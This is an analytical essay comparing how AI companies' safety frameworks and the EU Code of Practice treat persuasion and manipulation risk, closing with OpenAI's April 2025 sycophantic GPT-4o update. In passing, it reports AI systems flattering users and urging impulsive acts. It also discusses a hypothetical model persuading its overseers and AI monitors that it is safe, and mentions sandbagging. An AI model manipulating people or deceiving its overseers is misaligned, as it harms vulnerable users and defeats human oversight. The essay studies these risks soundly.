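The gap between OpenAI's Medium and High levels is very large. A model that wrote better than most columnists would stay at Medium until it matched someone who could change a whole country. OpenAI gave no example of such a person, and nobody could recruit a group of them to compare with a model. OpenAI called its levels speculative and expected to refine them.

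OpenAI reported that its 2024 model GPT-4o scored low in three of the four categories and borderline medium in persuasion. Because the highest category score set the overall rating, persuasion alone made GPT-4o a medium-risk model, according to its system card (the safety document published with it). By April 2025, OpenAI's recent models had reached medium for persuasion, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025). But the rule let OpenAI release medium-risk models, so the rating never prevented a release. When OpenAI removed the terms "low" and "medium" in 2025, it said this was because those levels were "not operationally involved" in its work.

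The same revision, on 15 April 2025, removed persuasion. OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), listed three other ways to handle it: the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave; limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying; and investigations of misuse, including covert influence operations. In the framework, OpenAI added that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It mentioned its work with C2PA, a group that develops standards for showing where digital content came from, and its support for state bills on the same subject in Florida and California.

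Version 2 keeps parts of the old category under other names. It places social engineering under long-range autonomy, as something a model might need to do during an attack that no human is directing, and deception under undermining safeguards. Long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards are both Research Categories, so OpenAI is still studying the danger that a model tricks somebody into giving up a password or misleads the people overseeing it. Neither list includes the use of a model to change what large numbers of people believe.

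### The five criteria

OpenAI now tracks a capability only if the risk meets five criteria, which it based partly on Meta's framework. It didn't go through the criteria one by one for persuasion, and wrote only that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", in a sentence about its definition of severe harm.

To count a risk as **plausible**, OpenAI must be able to identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm. For biology the path is short, since someone with basic training could get help making a known pathogen and then release it. The path for persuasion is longer because a campaign has to change many people's beliefs, those beliefs have to change how they vote or behave, and a government or crowd then has to do serious harm as a result. People could decide differently at any of these steps. Still, the criterion only requires that a path exist, so persuasion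 probably meets it.

OpenAI requires a risk to be **measurable**, meaning that the company can build or adopt tests of abilities that "closely track the potential for the severe harm". Its biology tests cover five stages of making a weapon, from the first idea to release, with expert-written questions on topics such as fixing failed laboratory procedures. A low score is fairly good evidence that a model isn't dangerous.

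Researchers can measure whether an essay changes its readers' opinions. It is much harder to estimate from that result the chance that persuasion by AI will lead to thousands of deaths, which also depends on who sees the message, how often, and what they hear from the other side. OpenAI stopped tracking even the risk from nuclear weapons, which is clearly severe enough, partly because it is so hard to study.

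OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It thinks a new pathogen as dangerous as the worst known ones could kill millions. A stolen election can badly harm a country, but it doesn't meet this definition because the harm isn't measured in deaths or dollars.

Fraud losses can be measured in dollars, but a scam that takes $2,000 from each victim would need 100 million victims to do $200 billion of damage. Many separate scams could add up to that over several years, and OpenAI's definition doesn't specify whether the losses must come from one event.

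The **net new** criterion requires that the outcome was out of reach with the tools of 2021, at the same scale, for the same kind of attacker or at the same cost. In 2021, a beginner could not have relied on a chatbot to explain why a lab culture had died, but governments and political parties had long been running influence campaigns. Even so, this criterion does little to support excluding persuasion, because it counts cost, and low cost was the reason OpenAI tracked persuasion. If a handful of people can now run a campaign that used to take a government's budget, that is new in OpenAI's sense.

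The harm must be **instantaneous or irremediable**, meaning that people feel it immediately or there is no feasible way to remedy it. Nobody can recall a contagious pathogen. False beliefs often take weeks or months to spread, so journalists and political opponents have time to answer them, and OpenAI has time to close the accounts involved. But a convincing false story on the night before a vote leaves almost no time for a reply, and countries rarely rerun elections.

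OpenAI's case depends mostly on how severe a risk is, whether it can be measured and whether the harm can be repaired. OpenAI cited severity in 2025. The other two considerations are close to the reasons it gave in 2026 for preferring to monitor for manipulation after release.

### Anthropic's reason and the industry's list

Anthropic's first policy covered only large-scale devastation that was "directly caused by an AI model" and would not have happened without the model. That wording fits persuasion badly, because the people the model persuades do the damage.

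In a footnote to version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, Anthropic gave a more specific reason for leaving out persuasion. It recognised the potential risks of highly persuasive models and was consulting experts, but considered the capability "not yet sufficiently understood to include in our current commitments". The policy also had a separate list of capabilities that needed significant investigation before Anthropic could set a threshold, and cyber operations were the only entry.

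"Not yet" suggests that a better understanding could change the decision. The current version, 3.4, drops the footnote and still has no threshold for persuasion. The changelog doesn't mention the subject. Anthropic now gives the general reason that it keeps the policy narrow to concentrate on its central measures against the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, and to meet additional legal requirements through other documents. One of these is the Frontier Compliance Framework, which Anthropic published in December 2025 to comply with California's law and which includes harmful manipulation among the risks it assesses. OpenAI also has manipulation in its compliance document and no threshold for it in its main policy.

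The fullest general defence of a short list is *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum describes four features of risks that suit these frameworks: AI adds something that existing tools don't, the harm could be severe and widespread, there is a credible path to it, and it could be immediate or irreversible. These correspond to four of OpenAI's five criteria. The Forum leaves out the fifth, measurability, so a risk that nobody can yet test for could still qualify under its version.

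The Forum also sets a lower bar for economic damage, at tens of billions of dollars. The $2,000 scam would cause $20 billion in losses if it had 10 million victims.

In June 2025, the Forum found consensus emerging on three areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and advanced autonomous behaviour, which includes AI that improves itself. Every member's framework covers at least two of them. The list leaves out persuasion, though the Forum expected that other areas might be added, and Google added its manipulation threshold three months later. Because the developers were describing their own policies, the consensus is much better evidence of what they could agree on at the time than of which risks are worst.

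### Why a rule that can stop a release needs a short list

A release threshold can force a company to hold back a finished product while its competitors sell theirs. Plenty of people inside the company will want to argue that the model hasn't crossed the threshold, and a clear threshold makes that harder. The Frontier Model Forum similarly recommends concrete triggers, which help developers avoid adding safeguards too early or too late. With a vague level such as "country-wide change agent", a company could make either mistake and defend it afterwards.

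The company also needs a safeguard to apply once a model crosses the threshold. In biology, it can filter a fairly narrow range of dangerous subjects without affecting most users. Persuasive skill is useful for job applications, charity appeals and leaflets about vaccination, so a filter strong enough to suppress it would mostly block legitimate work. The individual messages in an influence operation also don't have to look suspicious. The only sign may be that two hundred accounts are posting versions of the same message, which nobody can see until people are using the model. This is probably the best argument for OpenAI's preference for monitoring. But monitoring only works while the developer runs the model on its own computers, so a developer that publishes the weights can't see what other people do with them.

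Each extra category also takes work. OpenAI has to keep an up-to-date explanation of how each tracked risk could lead to severe harm, test for it before every release the framework covers, and prepare safeguards in case a model crosses the threshold. It was releasing models more often by the time it wrote the 2025 version of the framework. OpenAI said it set a high bar for severe harm so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and Anthropic similarly argued for saving its strictest safeguards for the most dangerous models.

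Tracking more risks also produces more false alarms. Suppose the tests for each risk wrongly flag one safe model in twenty, and that the errors are independent. With three tracked risks, about 14% of safe models will set off at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95³). With twelve, about 46% will (1 − 0.95¹²). If nearly half of safe releases set off an alarm, staff will get used to explaining alarms away and may eventually dismiss a real one about a pathogen.

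The Forum also argues that extreme risks usually come without adequate warning, so developers have to prepare before anything goes wrong. If a harm builds gradually, a developer can start with weaker measures and tighten them if they don't work. This works only if somebody notices the harm and the developer then acts on it.

The Forum also notes that governments generally recognise the dangers on its list, some of which international law already covers, whereas culture can affect how people see other AI risks. For example, countries disagree about what counts as legitimate political speech, so a company that held back a model for being too persuasive would have to take a political position.

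None of this establishes how short the list should be. In its 2023 beta, OpenAI also wanted a "relatively compact set" of categories, and it described the four it chose, which included persuasion, as the minimal set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision.

### Whether the criteria rule out slow harms in advance

The 2025 change divided safety experts (Fortune, 2025). The objection most relevant to the argument for a short list is that its criteria can exclude serious risks. A gradual loss of trust in elections, for example, could become very serious and still not qualify, because people don't feel it all at once and no test of a single model closely tracks it. Good tests may also be lacking only because nobody has put enough work into them, and a company that stops testing for a risk is less likely to discover how to measure it. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness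 Framework 2.0*, accepted that persuasion partly needs a response from society but didn't think this excused OpenAI.

Defenders of the short list can accept part of this. The criteria determine which risks can stop a release, and delaying one model by three months would do little about a ten-year decline in trust involving many companies' models. Rules on use, content labels and legislation can operate for the whole ten years. If nobody can measure the harm, whoever is in charge will have to decide whether to stop a release based on their own opinion.

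The wording of the fifth criterion also helps them. A harm must be instantaneous *or* irremediable, so a slow harm qualifies if no feasible remedy exists. The disagreement is then about whether remedies such as fact-checking and account bans work, which is an empirical question.

The reply is less convincing on measurement. OpenAI uses the Research Categories partly for risks it can't yet measure rigorously. If the only problem with persuasion were measuring it, it would belong there alongside nuclear weapons.

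Leaving persuasion off both lists requires a further argument, either that it is unlikely even to contribute to severe harm or that other policies deal with it well enough. OpenAI pointed to its other policies but didn't explain how the exclusion fits with its 2023 warning about persuasion as a weapon for controlling nation-states. It was also more flexible about AI self-improvement, which it tracks despite describing the danger as a "hard-to-track" acceleration with "hard-to-predict" consequences.

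## The case for adding a threshold for manipulation

OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework altogether but kept nuclear weapons as a Research Category, although they are hard for a private company to test for. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, accepted the decision on nuclear weapons but objected strongly to the removal of persuasion. He had considered persuasion one of the best parts of OpenAI's 2023 framework and thought other developers needed to add it to theirs.

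Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, had recommended thresholds for manipulation two months before OpenAI dropped it. Their paper, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), lists eight kinds of risk that call for limits, including persuasion and manipulation. The list is long because they define intolerable risk broadly. It can include harm to human rights, inequality or unwelcome changes to a society's values, as well as deaths and economic losses. Their November 2024 draft covered only malicious uses of advanced capabilities. They widened it after workshops and new policy drafts drew their attention to harms that build up gradually as AI spreads into important areas of life.

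Anyone who prefers OpenAI's narrower definition of severe harm can reject that starting point. The case for including manipulation is stronger if we start with outcomes that nearly everyone would call severe, then ask whether influence over people could lead to them.

### Political power, fraud and the loss of oversight

Raman and colleagues worry that targeted disinformation and propaganda could undermine democratic processes and social cohesion until a society becomes unstable. The harm could go beyond an unfair election result, because a group that takes power this way also gains control of the police and the army.

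Small effects could be enough. Imagine an election with 10 million votes and a margin of one percentage point. The loser is 100,000 votes behind and has to win over slightly more than 50,000 of the winner's supporters. If a private conversation changes one vote in fifty, that takes about 2.5 million conversations. A thousand canvassers who each manage thirty a day would need nearly three months. A model could hold all the conversations in an evening, if enough people were willing to talk to it. (The "one in fifty" is invented, and the argument depends heavily on it.)

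Private conversations also weaken the argument that opponents have time to reply. Opponents can see a false story on television and correct it, but if 2.5 million voters each read something different in a chat window, they may never find out what they have to answer. Raman and colleagues see the same danger in extremist recruitment, where covert, personalised conversations could radicalise people one at a time.

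The researchers would set the fraud threshold at the point where AI-assisted methods of extracting sensitive information or cloning identities outpace existing ones. Losses from fraud are easier to count than damage to a democracy. But this threshold overlaps with cybersecurity, under which they also mention fraud through social engineering, so a company could cover much of it by extending its cyber tests.

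Mowshowitz uses the argument about oversight to challenge OpenAI's requirement that a harm be instantaneous or irremediable. He agrees that being able to deal with a harm after it starts is a good reason to leave it out, but he worries that persuasion can stop people from wanting to deal with it. A model at OpenAI's old Critical level, able to convince almost anyone to act against their own interest, could presumably also convince them that it had not reached that level. It might also convince other AI systems, including any that a company uses as monitors. Mowshowitz thinks the problem starts well below Critical.

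This argument is most convincing for a small group of overseers who all deal with the same model. In a whole country, many people would never have spoken to the model, and some of them would have reasons to object. The argument also concerns a model that manipulates people without anyone directing it, perhaps for its own ends, whereas most proposals for a manipulation threshold concern people who misuse a model.

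Other critics focused on particular victims. Courtney Radsch, a fellow at Brookings and two other policy institutes, told Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, that persuasion could be "existentially dangerous" to children, people who know little about AI, and people in authoritarian states. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) also calls red lines on large-scale manipulation, psychological exploitation and children's safety a critical priority. That recommendation had notable support among participants in the discussions, but not full consensus.

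A threshold based on the average effect could miss these victims. If a model barely affects 99 out of 100 adults but strongly manipulates the other one, its average effect is small. To protect that person, a company would have to test vulnerable groups separately, which raises ethical problems.

### Whether to wait for better understanding

Anthropic said it left persuasion out in 2025 because nobody understood it well enough yet. Google DeepMind takes a similar view of the research, which it calls "nascent", and warns that it may change its manipulation level substantially. It included the level anyway and labelled it exploratory. The two companies seem to disagree mainly about what to do while the evidence is poor.

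Mowshowitz answers that a company should track a risk long before it becomes a problem, since that is the purpose of a preparedness framework. If OpenAI waits until persuasion is clearly dangerous, it will need tests and safeguards that it has not yet devised. He connects the omission with the deletion of the 2023 framework's provision for "unknown unknowns", dangers nobody had identified yet. The 2025 version leaves OpenAI to revise the document once it has identified such dangers.

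Raman and colleagues also argue for "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety when data are scarce. For example, to prevent a model from copying itself, they would leave a safety margin by setting the threshold several steps before that point. They add that crossing a threshold need not always stop development or release and may call only for more risk management. This partly answers the worry that a longer list of thresholds would produce too many false alarms, because a false alarm that leads to another month of study is far less disruptive than one that holds back a product.

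Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, also objected to the timing of OpenAI's decision. He told Goldman and Kahn that the downgrade looked like a mistake when language models were becoming more persuasive. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried more generally that companies might lower the priority of a risk just as their systems were "inching up" on it. Persuasion fits her description fairly well, because it was the category that had raised GPT-4o's overall rating to medium.

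But a risk can be worth studying without belonging in a release framework. Goldman and Kahn also spoke to a safety researcher from outside OpenAI who thought terms of service were a reasonable way to handle malicious persuasion. He called the risk more amorphous and ambivalent than weapons or cyberattacks, and hard to evaluate before release. Persuasion can also do good. In one experiment Goldman and Kahn mention, conversations with a chatbot led people to question conspiracy theories. OpenAI also said it would go on studying how persuasive its models are, so supporters of a threshold have to explain what it would add to that research.

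### What a formal category adds

According to Goldman and Kahn, OpenAI said it would stop assessing models for persuasion and manipulation before release. When persuasion was a tracked risk, OpenAI had to test for it and rate each model. Research outside the framework has no set schedule, and the company can publish the results late or not at all.

Outsiders used the published results. Raman and colleagues argued that manipulation deserved a threshold partly by citing OpenAI's finding that o3-mini wrote arguments about as persuasive as human ones. Mowshowitz used the old four-level scale to make his own estimates, and rated GPT-4 Turbo about 1.5 out of 4 for persuasion. Although the lower levels never stopped a release, he was sorry to lose them because they let people compare models and ask how dangerous "medium" was.

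Adding a category for manipulation also means that, before launch, somebody at the company has to write down whether the new model is close to the threshold and sign the answer. This may be the most practical benefit, and it doesn't require a very good test. Even a weak test can show that something has changed if the company repeats it on every model.

All of this depends on the company following its own framework. Bogen complained that developers were releasing models well before the documentation they had promised, or without publishing it at all. Goldman and Kahn reported that OpenAI had recently released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model.

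### How an outside assessment scored the omission

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares twelve companies' frameworks using 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. The study was done for SaferAI, a non-profit that rates how AI developers manage risk.

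Each criterion has a checklist. A company gets 0% if its framework doesn't mention the topic, 10% for barely acknowledging it, 25% for addressing part of it, 50% for a moderate treatment with important gaps, and 75%, 90% or 100% for increasingly complete treatments. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher initially scored three of the areas, another scored governance, and two more checked the scores for consistency.

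Overall scores were low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic came first with 34%, though it had no threshold for manipulation, and OpenAI got 33%. Google DeepMind, which had such a threshold, came fifth with 20%. The choice of risks accounts for only a small part of the overall score, so the score is a poor guide to whether developers should add a threshold for manipulation.

The scores for known risks are more relevant. OpenAI scored highest with 63%, followed by Google DeepMind with 43%, even though Google was the only company that covered all four areas Stelling and colleagues suggest: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and automated AI research. They attribute OpenAI's lead to how it subdivides the risks of autonomous models. They describe the subdivisions, such as sandbagging and undermining safeguards, as tracked, but in OpenAI's framework these are Research Categories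 with no thresholds.

OpenAI may also have scored higher than Google because it gave some explanation of the risks it left out. Neither OpenAI's 63% nor Google's 43% is a value on the scale, so the figures are presumably averages. A separate criterion is whether a company explains the risks it leaves out, and only Anthropic, OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 scored above 10% on it. If Google scored 75% for coverage and 10% for its explanations, its average would be 42.5%, which rounds to the published figure. OpenAI would reach its 63% with 75% for coverage and 50% for explanations. This account of the scores is only a guess from the arithmetic.

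Stelling and colleagues credit OpenAI and Meta with publishing criteria for including a risk, but point out that neither company explains why the excluded risks don't meet those criteria. This is the assessment's most useful finding for critics of the omission of manipulation. A company can meet the standard without adding a manipulation threshold. It only has to say which of its own criteria manipulation fails and why.

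The benchmark seems harsh as a grade for 2025 but reasonable as a list of what to work on. It is deliberately demanding, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would still score only 54%, because nearly half of the marks are for things no developer has fully done.

The assessment covers only the frameworks. OpenAI handles persuasion mainly through other policies and investigations of misuse, which received no marks. The assessment also left out Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which does include manipulation. This is fair if the aim is to find out what the companies have promised in the documents that can delay a release, but the marks don't show that a company does nothing about manipulation.

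Using the coverage criterion also assumes part of what critics need to prove. Manipulation is one of the four suggested areas, so a company with an excellent reason for excluding it would still lose marks. The researchers also assess whether a commitment is present, not how good it is. In their example, a company scores well for defining a threshold but sets it too high to catch anything. Google's mark therefore doesn't show whether its manipulation level would work.

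The scores involve judgement too. Cohere explicitly excluded nuclear risks and autonomous replication on the grounds that studies of them were methodologically immature, yet it scored no more than 10% for explaining its exclusions. Anthropic gave a similar reason for leaving out persuasion and scored higher, perhaps because of other passages in its policy. Stelling and colleagues publish their reasoning for every score, so readers can check such cases. They also disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third.

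### Google's manipulation level, phrase by phrase

Google DeepMind defines its manipulation threshold in terms of "manipulative capabilities", so the threshold depends on what a model can do, not on how often it manipulates people unprompted. Google lists it among its misuse risks, and the central case is a person using an obedient model to manipulate others. The framework covers models that evade human control separately. The framework doesn't define manipulation or distinguish it from persuasion.

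To reach Google's threshold, a model must be able to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior". A single spectacular success would not be systematic, but "substantially" could refer to the number of people affected or to how much each one changes. One model might shift ten million voters by half a percentage point, while another might completely change the minds of a dozen central bankers. Either could be very serious, and Google gives no figure that its testers could use to decide which one counts.

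The word "and" means that a model must change both people's opinions and their behavior to reach the level, so a test that finds a large change in opinions alone is not enough. This makes the level harder to reach and more relevant to real harm, since an opinion that someone never acts on is unlikely to hurt anybody.

These changes must occur "in identified high stakes contexts", which usefully excludes a chatbot that is very good at persuading people to switch coffee brands. But the framework doesn't list the contexts, so the result depends largely on whoever chooses them. A company that tested influence over voting and investment would learn little about recruitment into a violent movement.

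The influence must also happen "over the course of interactions with the model". Read literally, this covers a voter who talks to a chatbot but not one who reads a thousand social media posts that a campaign wrote with the same model. OpenAI's 2023 category included both fixed content and conversation. Google may have meant to cover both, but its wording suggests it had conversation in mind.

The last condition is that all of this is "reasonably resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale". As with weapons, "additional" means compared with a world without generative AI. "Expected" could mean that the harm must be severe after weighting it by its probability, or only that it would be severe if it happened. For example, if a model creates a 1% chance of $200 billion in damage, the possible harm is severe but the expected loss is $2 billion. The framework doesn't specify which reading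 applies or give a figure for "severe".

Google recommends Security Level 2+ for its manipulation level, as it does for its other misuse levels. It expects harm from manipulation to come more slowly than other kinds of harm and thinks society could defend itself against large-scale misuse, so it doesn't think stricter security is worth the loss of innovation.

OpenAI relied on similar considerations when it left persuasion to other policies and to society. Google used them to decide how strong its security should be, but kept its threshold for manipulation. Google's approach seems better, because a company can still test for a harm that is slow and partly reversible, and the slowness gives it time to act on the results.

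Google's framework has a lower tracked level for weapons but not for manipulation. A model that could do significant but not severe harm through manipulation would therefore not trigger any of the framework's safeguards. Google says it may add more lower levels as it develops its analysis of threats.

### Shanghai AI Laboratory's green, yellow and red zones

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Shanghai AI Lab, 2025) includes a numerical threshold for persuasion and sorts models into three zones. Developers can release green-zone models as usual and keep monitoring them. Yellow-zone models need stronger safeguards and controlled release. For red-zone models, developers should suspend development, release, or both until they have reduced the risk.

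For persuasion, the yellow line is a success rate of 60%. People rate their agreement with a statement from 1 to 10, discuss it with a model that is trying to move them towards the opposite view, and then rate it again. Any movement in the intended direction counts as a success. A model that scores above 60% is in the yellow zone, and the laboratory recommends a safety review, stricter training and limits on particular uses before further release.

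Anyone can check whether a model has crossed this line, which isn't true of Google's level, but the number is a poor measure of danger. Suppose that, out of 100 people, one model shifts the opinions of 61 by one point each and another shifts 40 by five points each, with no effect on the rest. Only the first model is in the yellow zone, even though the second changed opinions by more than three times as much in total (200 points against 61). The line also measures only stated opinions, on subjects such as nuclear energy and plastic packaging, so a model can cross it without changing what anyone does.

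Results also depend on who is being persuaded. The laboratory concluded that most models were in the yellow zone for persuasion, but only one of the nine it tested on people had passed 60%. The broader conclusion depends on tests in which models tried to persuade other models. The laboratory found that models are easier to persuade than people, and warned against treating them as substitutes for people.

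It reserves the red line for unacceptable, severe or autonomous mass manipulation. Its tests can't fully assess that, because each person has only one session with a model and nobody follows up with them afterwards. A full assessment would require long-term studies in real settings with many people and AI agents. The tests can measure the yellow line, but its connection with severe harm is weak.

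*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), an update to the same project, reported that newer reasoning models were significantly better at persuasion and manipulation than earlier ones. It also tested a safeguard, a training method that reduced opinion shifts by up to 62% without making models worse at general tasks. This is some evidence that a company would have a safeguard to apply once a model crossed a manipulation threshold. However, the persuasion tests again involved models influencing models, so they don't show that the method would protect people.

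The zones aren't binding either. The models in the 2025 report came from companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Alibaba, and the laboratory has no power over their releases.

### The European Union's Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places legal duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models. The Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, is a voluntary way for them to show they meet those duties. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), companies that sign get less paperwork and more legal certainty than those that prove compliance by other means.

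Only one of the Code's three chapters deals with severe risks, and the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces it in full. The chapter's drafters expected it to apply to between 5 and 15 companies. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, those companies must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They can't leave out manipulation even if they consider it unlikely or poorly understood.

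METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the Code, describes harmful manipulation as strategically distorting what people believe or do. The targets can be large populations or decision-makers in high-stakes positions, and the means can be persuasion, deception or personalised messages. This description clearly covers the dozen central bankers, which Google's wording leaves uncertain.

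For each of the four risks, a company that has signed must:

- write scenarios of how the harm could happen, and estimate its probability and severity
- test the model with methods at least as good as the state of the art, including open-ended tests that might turn up something unexpected
- define measurable tiers of risk based on capability, with at least one tier that the model has not reached
- give enough independent evaluators free access to its most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards
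- go ahead with development, release or use only if it finds the risk acceptable, after allowing a safety margin

If the risk isn't acceptable, the company must take steps such as withholding, restricting or recalling the model and adding safeguards, and then assess it again. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached so far.

The rule about tiers is the most important one for manipulation. The Code lets a company use other criteria where tiers don't suit a risk, but not for the four specified risks, including manipulation. OpenAI can leave persuasion out of its Preparedness Framework because the risk fails the framework's criteria, one of which is measurability. Under the Code, OpenAI has to find a way to measure manipulation and set a tier for it. The chapter's introduction cites the precautionary principle, particularly for risks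 where the scientific data don't yet allow a complete assessment.

OpenAI has signed the Code, but its published compliance framework has no tiers for manipulation. On a plain reading, that falls short of the Code's requirements. The version OpenAI gave regulators may contain more, since companies must send an unredacted copy to the EU's AI Office.

Under the Code, each company still writes its own tiers and decides how much risk is acceptable, but it has to justify both. Its risk estimates can be as loose as "moderate". A company could meet the formal requirement by setting its manipulation tier so high that no model will reach it for years. Unlike under a purely voluntary framework, however, the AI Office sees the justification and can question it.

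The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign any of it. TechInformed reported that Meta had called the Code too restrictive and that the first list of signatories included no Chinese companies. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that companies that sign can expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US government had complained that the Commission was forcing American companies to join. Companies that don't sign are still subject to the AI Act if they offer their models in the EU.

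### Whether the thresholds are too vague to trigger anything

A threshold can't delay a release if nobody can tell when a model has crossed it. Google's level doesn't define the contexts, the amount of change or the scale of harm, so a company under commercial pressure could nearly always argue that its model was still below it. Raman and colleagues suggest making a misinformation threshold more precise by specifying a percentage increase in reach, but they leave the percentage as "x". They also propose a threshold for misinformation that causes immediate severe harm, but people could observe that harm only after the model was in use. A vague threshold may even be worse than none if it convinces the public that the problem is under control.

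Supporters can reply that biology thresholds also started out vague. Mowshowitz, who is usually critical of OpenAI's framework, thought its biological and chemical definitions made more sense in the 2025 version than in the first. Some biology thresholds are still vague. Google's weapons level depends on scenarios the framework doesn't describe, and it uses the same undefined term, "severe scale", as the manipulation level. Its cyber level is arguably vaguer than either. Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve companies below 25% for defining how much risk they will tolerate, in any area. Few existing thresholds would remain if vagueness were enough to rule one out.

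Vague biology thresholds have also led companies to act. As Shanghai AI Lab noted in 2025, OpenAI had classified its ChatGPT Agent as High for biology and chemistry, and Anthropic had applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4, partly as a precaution. A company willing to act when it can't rule out danger doesn't need an exact threshold, though it does need tests good enough to give it reason to worry.

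In biology, testers could compare models with human experts, and Shanghai AI Lab set one of its biology lines this way. Experts scored 38.4% on one test of fixing laboratory procedures and 79.0% on another, and the laboratory set the line at their average error rate across the two tests, 41.3%. It called its biology lines preliminary and wanted a much deeper analysis of threats before anyone relied on them. But the 41.3% line is at least based on expert performance, whereas the 60% line for persuasion has no human comparison behind it. Researchers could create one by giving professional canvassers or sales staff the same task as the model.

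The comparison with biology also holds only if someone keeps improving the threshold. OpenAI dropped its persuasion levels instead of refining them. Google's list of changes for April 2026 includes stronger security for manipulation but no change to the level's wording.

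## The case for governing how models behave in use

A capability threshold, however precise, only matters when a model gets better at something. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that his neighbours are spying on him, and the chatbot agrees because he seems to want agreement. A model well below any threshold could do this, since it takes no special skill at persuasion. If a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users does it even rarely, it could harm thousands of people while its scores on persuasion tests stay the same.

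People who take this third view agree that manipulation is a serious problem, but they would address it by governing how models behave with ordinary users. They care more about what a model tends to do than what it can do, and about how many people a harmful tendency affects. OpenAI moved partly in this direction on 15 April 2025, when it left persuasion to its behaviour rules and other policies. Nine days later, it began releasing an update that tested those rules.

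### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o had been in ChatGPT for nearly a year, and OpenAI regularly adjusted its personality. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how such an update works. The company trains the model on examples of ideal answers, then has it write its own. Reward signals score the model's answers, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

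The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that ChatGPT users give. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding back sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Users often prefer answers that agree with them, so their ratings probably made the model more sycophantic. OpenAI called this an early assessment and published it only a week after the release.

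The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding and chat. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with other people's. Those who got the new version seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch were mostly about malicious users, and none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on emotional reliance, but the release process did not yet include their work.

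Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were mainly worried about its tone and style, and nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the good test results, and launched the update.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Besides flattering people, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

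Afterwards, OpenAI promised to:

- approve a model's behaviour explicitly before each launch, and treat problems with personality, deception or reliability as reasons to block it
- add tests for sycophancy and give more weight to what hands-on testers report
- sometimes let volunteers try a new version early
- announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations

A persuasion threshold would almost certainly not have stopped this release. GPT-4o's earlier persuasion rating had not prevented its release, and nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the update made the model better at arguing. A model that agrees with everybody might even do worse on a test of its ability to change people's minds.

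But OpenAI responded by adding another condition for release. It promised to block launches based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even when it couldn't perfectly quantify the problem. If testers' impressions are enough to block a flattering model, the difficulty of measuring persuasion seems a weaker reason to leave it off every list of risks that can block a release.

### How many users show signs of crisis or reliance

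OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated how many users showed signs of serious trouble in a given week and compared an updated version of GPT-5 with earlier models.

| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Estimated fall in substandard answers in real use | Fall on hard cases, rated by clinicians against GPT-4o | Automated test score, before and after |
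|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% | 39% | 27% to 92% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (includes less explicit signs) | 65% | 52% | 77% to 91% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | About 80% | 42% | 50% to 97% |

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of more than 800 million weekly ChatGPT users around that time. Of 800 million users, 0.15% is 1.2 million people and 0.07% is 560,000. Some people show more than one sign, so the rows overlap.

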